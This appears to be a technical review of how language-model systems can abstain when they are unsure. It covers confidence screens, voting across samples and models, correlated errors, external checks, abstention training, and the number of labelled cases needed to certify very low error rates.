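Sampling ten answers costs about ten times as much as sampling one, and companies that sell access to a model often hide its internal activations. Asking the model whether it stands by its answer is cheaper and doesn't require those activations. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, did this with 20 models and 524 test items in six groups, covering skills such as attention and social reasoning. For each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet on it. An answer scored 3 if the model kept it and bet on it, 2 if it kept it without betting, 1 if it withdrew it but bet on it, and 0 if it withdrew it without betting.

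Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best. It was right on 92.7% of all items. On the 30% with the highest scores, it was right 98.7% of the time, with about two errors in 157 answers. The table shows the accuracy of six of the models on the more confident half of their answers.

| Model | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy on the more confident half | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.7% | 97.7% | 0.717 |
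| GPT-5.4 | 92.4% | 97.0% | 0.646 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.7% | 96.9% | 0.617 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.0% | 94.6% | 0.539 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 94.3% | 0.522 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.3% | 71.0% | 0.031 |

With a perfect ranking, none of the six would have made any errors in that half. Sonnet's selective risk of 2.3% was the lowest of all 20 models at this coverage.

The four-level score is part of the problem. It allows at most four thresholds, and many models used little of its range. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.6% of its answers, and those it kept were right no more often than those it withdrew. If most answers have the top score, "the most confident 30%" depends on how the analysis orders tied answers, and Cacioli gives no rule for that. The results for Gemma 3 1B suggest that the order matters. Its score ranked answers slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.483, yet its accuracy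 rose by 12.6 points at half coverage. A chance ordering of ties could easily produce that gain, though Cacioli calls it an artefact of the model's low overall accuracy. Sonnet's 98.7% may therefore be too high or too low. A finer scale might also rank answers better, since among the 14 models with informative scores, those that withdrew answers more often had higher AUROCs.

DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, kept only 18.1% of its answers, and just a quarter of these were right, while 98.6% of the answers it withdrew were right. At 10% coverage, its accuracy was 11.3%. An operator who trusted this score would let most of the errors through and send nearly all the correct answers to a person.

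R1 was probably not confident in its wrong answers. Reversing the score would change its AUROC from 0.031 to 0.969, far above any other model's. R1 separated right answers from wrong ones so well, though in the wrong direction, that it more likely misunderstood the question than failed to recognise its errors. The problem may also have come from one part of the test. R1's AUROC was exactly zero on a group of 72 items about planning ahead, but 0.504 on another group, about what guessing would give. R1 kept roughly 71 wrong answers in total, so nearly all of them could have come from those 72 items. Cacioli did not test the cause, which could be checked by asking for a percentage instead of a bet. Whatever the cause, a modest set of labelled cases would have revealed the inversion.

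A model's score can also be informative overall but useless on one kind of work. Sonnet's AUROC was 0.965 on executive function tasks, such as following a changing rule, but 0.485 on planning items. Several other models with informative overall scores also did little better than chance, or worse, on some kinds of item. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, had an AUROC of 0.466 on attention items.

On long tasks, models also have to judge unfinished work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A model could make up to 70 tool calls per task, for example to open a file or run a test, and after each call it estimated the probability that it would eventually succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became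 substantially less so. In only four of the ten models, the estimate made after finishing the work separated successes from failures significantly better than the estimate made after the first step. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

A higher threshold would correct overconfidence if it raised all the estimates by the same amount. But if confidence rises between the fifth step and the fiftieth while the chance of success does not, a threshold that suits the fifth will be too low at the fiftieth. The more serious problem is that the estimates don't separate successes from failures any better, because no change of threshold can make up for that.

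Feedback helped some models. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming jobs in a row, paying a dollar for success and charging a dollar for failure. They chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them. After several failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 declined about half the jobs and made a profit, though it still overestimated its chances. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. The gain came mostly from declining more jobs, as the models became only slightly better at telling which ones they could do.

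### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials and never gave the right answer, 1. Asking repeatedly can expose errors like these because the answers disagree, even when none of them is right, but it can't expose a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

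The effect on the error floor is easy to calculate. Suppose that each question has one likely wrong answer, which the model gives with probability w, and that it gives the right answer with probability r. If the system answers only when k independent samples agree, its selective risk is

R_k = E[wᵏ] / (E[wᵏ] + E[rᵏ]),

where E is again the average over all questions. As k grows, wᵏ shrinks to nothing for every question except those with w = 1. The floor that remains is the number of questions the model always gets wrong, divided by the number on which it never wavers.

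Suppose a model answers a million questions. It always gets 989,000 right, always gives the same wrong answer to 1,000, and is right half the time on the other 10,000. With one answer per question, it makes about 6,000 errors, or 0.6%. Requiring ten samples to agree removes nearly all the errors on the unstable questions and lowers selective risk to 0.102%. A hundred samples would lower it to 0.101%. No number of samples would reach a target of 0.1%, because the model repeats the same wrong answers to the 1,000 questions it always gets wrong.

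Researchers only partly know how real models' errors divide between the two kinds. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent evidence, from a Google DeepMind test of simple questions. The test has 544 questions in families of four close variants. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The team tested 18 models several times on each question, then compared the share of families each model can solve when given four tries with the share it solves consistently across repeated runs and variants.

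The top five models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try and solved every family when given four tries. But on average, they solved only 85.8% of the families consistently. The gap between the share of families a model could solve in four tries and the share it solved consistently was 7.6 percentage points for the best model and 80.1 for the worst. Rojas (2026) identifies the best model as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

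The gap includes more than random errors. Kelly and colleagues call a model inconsistent if it solves the same question on some runs and not on others, or if it reliably solves one question but fails a close variant. Repeating a question exposes the first problem, but exposing the second may require changing the wording or picture. The errors also seem to cluster. Suppose that passing a family of four variants requires 16 right answers, from four runs of each variant. If every answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would pass only 61% of the families. The top models passed far more, so their errors must fall repeatedly on the same few questions. This makes resampling less useful, because it works best when errors are spread thinly over many questions.

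These rates would overstate how often models fail on ordinary simple questions, because the researchers built each family around a question that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once in four tries. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with these than with text. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), 316 of the 544 questions include images, so a system that handles only text would probably do better. The published results give accuracy but not confidence, so they show how often strong models make errors but not how many of those errors a good confidence score would catch.

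In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues tested whether a model's confident errors recur when the request changes. They compared the errors a model made under seven kinds of realistic request. For each pair, they measured overlap as the number of questions in both sets of errors divided by the number in at least one. For Llama on Natural Questions, with the first token's probability as the certainty score, the overlap was 26% for high-certainty errors and 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. All six models they tested showed the same pattern. The errors that pass a confidence threshold are therefore also the most likely to recur on a second request. Still, if two sets are equally large, a 26% overlap means that only about 41% of the high-certainty errors under one request recur under the other, so rewording the question would expose many of the rest.

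### Where confident errors come from

Kalai and colleagues trace the errors of language models to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to reproduce the statistical patterns of a very large body of text. They prove that this leads to errors even if every sentence in the text is true. The argument turns the model into a judge: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that judges badly must also write false statements. If e is its error rate as a judge, on an even mix of valid statements and random false ones, then its error rate as a writer is at least

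2e − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ measures miscalibration. Both corrections are usually small after pretraining, because false statements far outnumber valid ones and the training objective rewards calibration.

A model can have a high e on birthdays because no pattern links a name to a date, so it can only know the birthdays in its training text. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the text is a good estimate of the share that never appear. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know" each time, but then it would no longer reproduce the patterns of its training text.

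This explains errors in general better than it explains confident ones. A calibrated model that has never seen a person's birthday would spread its probability over many dates. Its answers would vary, as they did in the three attempts at Kalai's birthday, and their confidence scores would be low, so abstaining at low confidence would prevent most of the errors. Two other causes that Kalai and colleagues list better explain confident errors. One is false statements in the training text, which a model can learn as firmly as facts. The other is a model poorly suited to the task. For example, a language model may receive DEEPSEEK as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counts them correctly. Neither cause accounts for the errors in *HACK*, where the model had given the right answer six times.

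The second stage, post-training, turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, an answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average and an abstention scores zero, so even a wild guess does better on average than abstaining. A developer who tunes a model for high scores will end up with one that guesses without any sign of doubt.

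Post-training can also damage the confidence score. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of post-training. A loss of calibration need not raise the error floor, however, because the right answers may gain as much confidence as the wrong ones. In *HACK*, for example, instruction training pushed the probabilities of many of Mistral's errors up from 0.5 to 0.9. Simhi and colleagues fitted a new cut-off for the trained model, and against it the share of high-certainty errors rose from 17.6% to 22.4% on TriviaQA but fell from 39.6% to 28.7% on Natural Questions.

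As a remedy for guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. This is Chow's rule in the form of an exam. They suggest targets such as 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, with penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. At the confidence of 0.99999 that a target error rate of 0.001% calls for, the penalty would be 99,999 points. A single mistake would cancel almost a hundred thousand right answers, and a test of ordinary length could not tell a model that meets the target from one that makes ten times as many errors.

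## What brings the error floor down

Lowering the error floor requires either new information about which answers are wrong or a model that gets them right. A second score, repeated sampling, another model or an outside check can supply that information, and further training can change the answers. Each remedy has removed some confident errors in experiments but leaves a kind that it can't detect.

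### A second score

A model can be confidently wrong because the question has no right answer. If asked when Einstein won a second Nobel Prize, it may give a year as fluently as it would for a valid question. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether a single confidence score can catch both these errors and ordinary ones.

Wagner tested five language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, a collection of questions, some of which have no definite answer. A score from the token probabilities was higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but it hardly separated wrong answers to answerable questions from answers to unanswerable ones. A probe trained on the models' internal activations recognised unanswerable questions almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for a classifier trained on the token probabilities. But unlike the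 correctness probe of Phillips and colleagues, it scored right and wrong answers to answerable questions nearly the same.

Wagner's system answers only if its confidence score and a second score both clear their thresholds. To be certified, it had to be shown with 90% confidence that the system answers at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and gives at most 50% of the model's wrong answers to answerable ones. Coverage is the share of the model's right answers that the system gives, not the share of all inputs it answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, certified coverage was 31% using the confidence score alone and 75% using two thresholds. Training a single score that combines the two raised it to 81%. With the 14B model, certified coverage was 47% using two thresholds, and the system could not be certified using the confidence score alone.

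These figures rest on very few cases. The test for Llama contained 16 right answers, so the step from 31% to 75% is a difference of seven answers. The limit of 50% is also lenient. Llama got 42% of the answerable questions right, and if the system gave 75% of those right answers and half of the wrong ones, 48% of the answers it gave to these questions would be wrong. No stricter limit was certified for any of the models, partly because each certification set held only 18 to 22 wrong answers.

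SelfAware also overstates the probe's performance, because its unanswerable questions have a distinctive vocabulary. A classifier that saw only the words of the question reached an AUROC of 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real Reddit questions, some of which rest on a false assumption. There the probe's AUROC fell to between 0.69 and 0.73, while the token probabilities did little better than chance.

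The weaker signal was still useful. When Wagner told Llama to point out false assumptions, it flagged 74% of the questions that had one and 57% of those that didn't. When Wagner used the probe to choose which questions got that instruction, the rates fell to 42% and 14%. But a confident wrong answer to a sound question scores high enough on both scales to pass both thresholds.

### Repeated sampling and voting

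Besides exposing answers that vary, repeated sampling can correct errors if the system takes a vote among the samples. In the scheme that Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used, the system keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that each sample is right with probability p and that only one wrong answer competes. The right answer's lead then grows by one vote with probability p and shrinks by one with probability 1 − p, until it reaches k or −k. The wrong answer wins with probability

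1 / (1 + [p/(1 − p)]ᵏ).

| Chance that one sample is right | Wrong answer wins, k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001% | 0.00000001% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.14% | 0.0017% |
| 60% | 40% | 23% | 12% |
| 40% | 60% | 77% | 88% |

When p is above one half, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote divides the odds of an error by p/(1 − p), which is 99 in the first row. This ratio is less than 1 if p is below one half, so each vote added to the required lead then makes an error more likely.

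Meyerson and colleagues tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. They made a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, for each move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position.

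The model's error rate was roughly one in a thousand moves, so without voting it would have made about a thousand errors. With a required lead of three votes, the formula gives about one wrong move in a billion, which makes the chance of any error in the whole solution about 0.1%. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. At this error rate, raising the lead by one vote allows a task about a thousand times as long.

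The formula assumes that no wrong answer is likelier than the right one at any step, and one move came close to breaking that assumption. Most moves needed three votes, but move 10,241 needed 18. The prompt listed the discs on each peg from bottom to top. In the two wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model mistook the first disc on one peg's list for the top one and put disc 13 on a peg whose top disc was disc 2. The two answers wrote the resulting position differently, so votes for the same illegal move were split between two candidates. If the model had written the position the same way each time, those votes would have been counted together and the wrong move might have won.

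They also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, because these are often signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. This had little effect on the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Such repeated errors can make the vote choose a wrong answer, and they occurred on well above the one or two moves that would be expected if errors were independent.

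The puzzle suits voting unusually well. The prompt supplied the strategy, each move had one right answer, and a short conventional program could have found every move. For questions in general, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. An answer can be the most common without a majority, so a right answer that appears in only 30% of samples can still win the vote if the wrong answers are all different.

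A system that may abstain can use the number of samples a vote takes as a confidence score. If it stopped after ten samples, it would have passed move 10,241 to a person. But when the model makes the same mistake every time, the vote ends after three samples, as quickly as on the easiest move.

### Agreement between different models

A second model might not share the first one's fixed mistakes. Suppose two models each get 1% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and the system answers only when they agree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% × 1% = 0.01% of questions. The system then answers about 98% of questions and abstains on the other 2%, and the error rate on the questions it answers falls from 1% to about 0.01%.

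Independence does all the work in this calculation. Let ε be each model's error rate and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the models always fail on the same questions. Then

P(both wrong) = ε² + ρ · ε(1 − ε).

| Correlation ρ | Both wrong, per million questions | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 98.0% | 0.010% |
| 0.01 | 199 | 98.0% | 0.020% |
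| 0.1 | 1,090 | 98.2% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5,050 | 99.0% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100% | 1% |

A correlation of 0.01 doubles the error rate, and one of 0.1 raises it about elevenfold. The effect grows as errors become rarer, because ε² shrinks much faster than ε. At an individual error rate of 0.01%, a correlation of 0.1 would make joint errors about a thousand times as common as they would be if errors were independent.

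Questions with more than two possible answers offer some extra protection, because two models can give different wrong answers, and the system then abstains. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often wrong models agree, using more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%.

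These rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure ρ, but they can be combined with it. If two models each have a 1% error rate on questions with four options, and their errors are independent and their wrong choices random, they would agree on a wrong answer 33 times in a million, and the system's error rate would be 0.0034%. With ρ at 0.1 and the measured 60% rate of agreement, they would agree on a wrong answer 654 times in a million, and the system's error rate would be 0.067%.

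Buying the second model from another company only modestly reduces shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that, after adjusting for accuracy, the errors of two models from the same company matched only 2 percentage points more often than those of other pairs on the first leaderboard, and 7 points more often on the second. The more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched, even when they had different makers and designs. A safety-critical system would use the most accurate models available, whose errors are the least independent.

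Some of the matching errors may be mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes one such case, in which 37 models all chose the same "wrong" answer because the question was flawed. But it also found that all 37 models missed 160 of about 12,000 questions, often with different answers.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. All 15 were wrong together on 1.6% of the questions. Even if each model had been wrong on 40% of the questions, independent errors would have made all 15 wrong together on only about one question in a million.

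*Odds Law* (2026) proves that adding voters can lower the error rate of a majority vote only to the share of situations in which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If 0.5% of cases mislead most models, no committee of such models can get its error rate below 0.5% by majority vote. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) derives a similar floor from a different statistical model. Requiring unanimity instead of a majority would send many of these cases to a person, but not those in which every model gives the same wrong answer.

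Using one model to grade another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it made the same errors.

### Checking against something outside the model

A search result, a test or a proof checker doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it can expose a confident error as easily as a low-confidence one. This only works if the system runs the check on confident answers.

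*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) has a language model judge whether another model's answer to a factual question is right. If the judge's confidence clears a threshold, the system accepts its verdict. If not, the system searches the web, adds the results to the prompt and asks the judge again. It accepts the second verdict if the judge's confidence clears a second threshold, and otherwise abstains. The system sets both thresholds together using a calibration set. Combining the two stages let it accept substantially more verdicts at the same target error rate than either stage did alone.

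With the largest judge and a target of 20%, the system accepted about 45% of the verdicts on TriviaQA without a search. That saves money, but the system never checks the confident errors among them against evidence that might correct them. Suppose 0.5% of those unsearched verdicts were wrong. Even if the searches made every other verdict right, and the system accepted them all, its error rate would still be 0.23%. An operator with a very low target would have to search in every case, and would then depend on the accuracy and relevance of the sources. If a web page repeats a common falsehood, or the search finds a page about someone else with the same name, the evidence makes the judge more confident in the wrong verdict.

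Tests are a stricter check on computer programs than an opinion because they run the code, but a wrong program may still pass. If 0.1% of wrong programs pass, a single attempt is fairly safe. But developers often let a model try again until the tests pass. On a task that the model can't solve, the probability that at least one of a thousand independent attempts passes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The system should therefore limit the number of attempts and abstain when they run out.

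A proof checker closes that gap for any property that engineers can state in formal logic. For example, some automated solvers write out a proof when they conclude that a set of constraints has no solution, and a separate program, sometimes itself formally verified, checks each step. Tan distinguishes whether the checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only what satisfies the formal specification, from whether the specification captures what the engineers need, which even a perfect checker can't establish.

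Suppose a model produces a million designs, of which 50,000 violate the specification and another 500 satisfy it but fail in use because the specification omits a load. A sound checker rejects all 50,000, however confident the model was. Of the 950,000 designs it accepts, 500 are bad, an error rate of 0.053%. More computing power won't lower this floor, but an engineer who notices the missing load can remove all 500 errors at once.

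Tan applied these ideas to part of an aircraft wing. An AI system wrote a program that generates the part's geometry, and the result passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. A later stress calculation with conventional software gave favourable values. For some criteria, however, the results had not been shown to hold steady on a finer computational grid, so the procedure withheld a pass and referred them to an engineer. This form of abstention depends on whether the required evidence exists and does not use a confidence score. Tan reports no error rate, and one part is too few to estimate one.

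### Training models to abstain

Developers can also train a model to say "I don't know". The TruthRL method gives the model one point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer, and gives a fixed reward, normally zero, for abstaining. When abstaining earns zero, this is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests with a confidence target of 0.5.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, tested whether such training makes a model better at spotting its errors. Using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three collections of factual questions, they compared TruthRL with an ordinary threshold on the same starting models, set so that both systems answered the same number of questions. TruthRL made fewer errors, but not because it was better at choosing when to abstain. The starting model had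 wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained and 84.6% of those on which a semantic entropy threshold abstained.

The advantage came from better answers. Suppose the starting model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and the system withholds 300 answers. If 85% of the withheld answers are wrong, 145 errors remain among the 700 answers given, an error rate of 20.7%. On average, TruthRL corrected more answers than it made wrong, and the difference was about 5% of the answers given. In this example, that removes another 35 errors and lowers the error rate to 15.7%.

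This suggests training for accuracy alone and having the system abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues did this, using a probe to score confidence, and got an average error rate of 26.0%, compared with 26.9% for TruthRL and 31.5% for the same kind of probe on the untrained models. They had to refit the probe after training, because accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals worse. The lowest error rate in any of their comparisons was 2.1%, when the system answered 46% of the questions.

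A threshold also gives the operator control over the error rate, which adjusting TruthRL's reward for abstaining does not. Raising that reward from −0.5 to 0.5 changed coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and collection, although in theory it should raise the confidence the model needs before answering from 25% to 75%.

Training can go wrong more badly than that. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, show that a model may learn to abstain on everything. Once it nearly always abstains, it produces almost no successes for standard reinforcement learning to work with. Their alternative is to maximise

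(1 − c) · log P(success) + c · log(1 − P(error)),

where c, between 0 and 1, sets the degree of caution. The first term falls without limit as successes disappear, which pushes the model to keep trying.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way was tested on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. When instructed to attempt every problem, it got 79.1% of them wrong. At the most cautious setting, c = 0.8, it got only 8.9% wrong, and its success rate was just 3.1 percentage points lower. If it did attempt every problem in the first case, its success rate fell from 20.9% to 17.8%. It would then have answered about 27% of the problems at the cautious setting, and a third of those answers would have been wrong.

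The push to keep trying may leave some errors in place. Suppose the model solves a problem in a share p of its attempts and can choose only how often to attempt it. If p is below c, the formula's value is highest when the model attempts the problem in a share (1 − c)/(1 − p) of cases. With c = 0.8 and p = 0.1, the model would attempt the problem 22% of the time and answer wrongly 20% of the time, whereas under Chow's rule it would always abstain. But in actual training, when none of the sampled attempts succeeds, the update only favours abstaining, which probably helps explain why the measured error rate was lower.

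Training has an advantage over thresholds when a task consists of many actions, because it can keep the model out of situations where errors are likely. Arora and colleagues trained another model to play Minesweeper, where uncovering a mine ends the game. With a moderate reward for stopping safely, the model hit a mine in 6.0% of games instead of 17.0% and completed 77.4% of boards instead of 67.4%.

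Training can also target the confidence score. Luo and colleagues rank a large batch of answers by the model's stated confidence. A right answer earns a reward and a wrong one a penalty, and both are larger the higher the answer ranks. They compared this with training for accuracy alone, on questions that the models either all got right or all got wrong. The model trained only for accuracy gave its right answers an average confidence of 1.00 and its wrong ones 0.98. With the ranking reward, the averages were 0.89 and 0.52.

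That is a much better separation, but it didn't remove the error floor. Luo and colleagues aimed for 75% accuracy on 1,273 medical exam questions of a kind the model had not trained on. Training for accuracy alone never reached that target on the validation questions. With the ranking reward, the model reached 78.9% on the test, but it answered only 38 questions (3.0%) and got eight of them wrong. The threshold was already at 1.0, the highest confidence the model can state, so a stricter setting could not have removed those eight errors.

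## How many labelled cases it takes to certify a rare error rate

After lowering a system's error floor, an operator still has to show that its selective risk is below the target. The usual evidence is the number of wrong answers among labelled cases. For a very low target, that number has to be zero or close to it, and even zero is weak evidence unless the operator has checked a great many answers.

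### The zero-error rule

Suppose the operator fixes the threshold first and then checks n answers that score above it, drawn independently from the kind of inputs the system will meet in use. If the true selective risk is R, all n answers are right with probability (1 − R)ⁿ. A system with a selective risk above α therefore passes this test with a probability of less than (1 − α)ⁿ. A certificate may be wrong with probability at most δ, so the operator needs

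(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, and so n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

When α is small, ln(1 − α) is almost exactly −α. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), −ln δ is about 3, so the rule becomes n ≈ 3/α.

| Target error rate α | Error-free answers needed, 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 69,075 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 690,773 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 2,995,731 | 6,907,752 |

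Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% makes a false certificate fifty times less likely and takes only 2.3 times as many cases, while each tenfold cut in the target error rate takes ten times as many. At 95% confidence, a target of one in a thousand takes 2,995 error-free cases, or about 250 hours of labelling if an expert needs five minutes per case. A target of one in a million takes about three million cases and 250,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work. A target of one in a billion would take about three billion, so anyone with such a target has to rely on other evidence, such as records from operation.

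*How Many Categories Are Enough?* (Thai and Nguyen, 2026) shows that any fixed procedure that has to work for every possible distribution of errors needs at least 14, 29 and 59 error-free cases to certify error rates of 20%, 10% and 5% at 95% confidence. The formula above gives the same three numbers, so no cleverer analysis of this kind could certify those rates with fewer cases.

### When the calibration set contains errors

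If k of the n answers are wrong, the highest selective risk that is still compatible with the result is the value b that solves

Σ (n choose j) · bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, with j running from 0 to k.

The left side is the chance of seeing k errors or fewer when the true rate is b. Statisticians call this the exact binomial or Clopper–Pearson bound, and for k = 0 it reduces to the zero-error rule. For a target of 0.1% at 95% confidence:

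| Errors found | Answers needed | Error rate in the calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 0% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 0.021% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 0.032% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 0.039% |
| 17 | about 25,500 | 0.067% |

Allowing one error adds about 1,750 cases to the test, and each further error adds somewhat fewer. The operator has to choose the row before the test starts, because someone who plans for 2,995 cases, finds one error and then extends the test to 4,740 has had two chances to pass. A system with a selective risk of exactly 0.1% would pass 7.6% of such tests instead of 5%.

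The zero-error test also often rejects systems that meet the target. A system with half the target error rate passes with probability (1 − α/2)ⁿ, which is close to the square root of δ, or 22%. Even a system with a tenth of the target rate fails about one time in four. To give the system with half the target rate a 90% chance of passing, a test has to allow up to 17 errors in about 25,500 answers, 8.5 times as many cases as the zero-error test uses. A developer therefore needs either a model with an error rate far below the target or a calibration set much larger than the 3/α rule suggests.

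Because the failure rate is high, developers may also be tempted to test again. If a developer runs the zero-error test up to ten times, with fresh cases each time, a system with exactly the target error rate has a 40% chance of passing at least once. Keeping that overall chance at 5% would require δ = 0.5% for each test, which takes 5,296 error-free cases per test.

### Labels bought and inputs screened

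All these numbers count only answers above the threshold, because cases on which the system abstains don't help certify its error rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) shows why. Every calibration case is withheld, answered correctly or answered wrongly. If the system answered n of them, the number of wrong answers follows a binomial distribution that depends only on n and the selective risk.

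With the threshold fixed, the operator can therefore run the system on unlabelled inputs and buy labels only for those it answers. Coverage then affects the number of inputs to screen but not the number of labels. For a target of 0.1%:

| Coverage | Inputs to screen | Labels to buy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4,992 | 2,995 |
| 10% | 29,950 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 299,500 | 2,995 |

Screening is easy when inputs are plentiful, as with web queries. But a clinic that takes 20,000 scans a year and has a system with 10% coverage would need a year and a half to collect enough answered scans for a target of 0.1%, and 15 years for 0.01%. Routine work doesn't supply the missing labels either, because people label the cases the system withholds, and the error rate covers only the cases it answers.

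The cases also have to be independent, and data sets often contain fewer independent cases than they seem to. Thai and Nguyen studied how to set an alarm threshold for systems that inspect products for defects, so that false alarms would stay rare on a product category the system had never seen. They had 72 to 191 images for certifying each threshold, but the images covered only three or four categories. When they treated each image as a case, they could certify a usable threshold in 37–60% of tests. But certifying a threshold for new categories means counting each category as one case, and even a false-alarm target of 20% requires 14 categories. Counted this way, all 960 configurations they tried failed, and more photographs of the same products would not have helped. Similarly, a hundred questions about one patient's record may count as little more than one case.

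### How much the choice of bound matters

The exact binomial bound applies to answers that are simply right or wrong. Many methods use general-purpose bounds instead, which also handle graded errors. The best known is Hoeffding's inequality, which puts the selective risk below

R̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where R̂ is the error rate in the calibration set. The second term is the same whether half the answers are wrong or none. With no errors, it falls to α only when n reaches ln(1/δ)/(2α²), which grows with the square of 1/α. A target of 0.1% then takes about 1.5 million error-free cases instead of 2,995.

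The empirical Bernstein bound does better because it uses the variance of the errors, which is small when errors are rare. A newer approach treats the test as a series of bets. The operator starts with a stake of 1 and bets that each answer is right. Each result multiplies the stake by 1 + κ(α − r), where κ is the size of the bet, α is the target risk, and r is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. If the true risk is α or more, the stake doesn't grow on average, and it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. A stake of 20 therefore certifies with 95% confidence that the risk is below α.

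| Bound | Error-free cases for 1% | For 0.1% | For 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Betting, with κ at most 0.5 | about 600 | about 6,000 | about 60,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | about 860 | about 8,600 | about 86,000 |
| Hoeffding | about 15,000 | about 1.5 million | about 150 million |

The betting row uses the cap on κ that Kotte set. With the largest allowed bet, κ = 1/(1 − α), each right answer multiplies the stake by 1/(1 − α), so the stake reaches 1/δ after the same number of cases as the zero-error rule requires. But at this bet size the first error reduces the stake to zero, so smaller bets are safer when some errors are likely.

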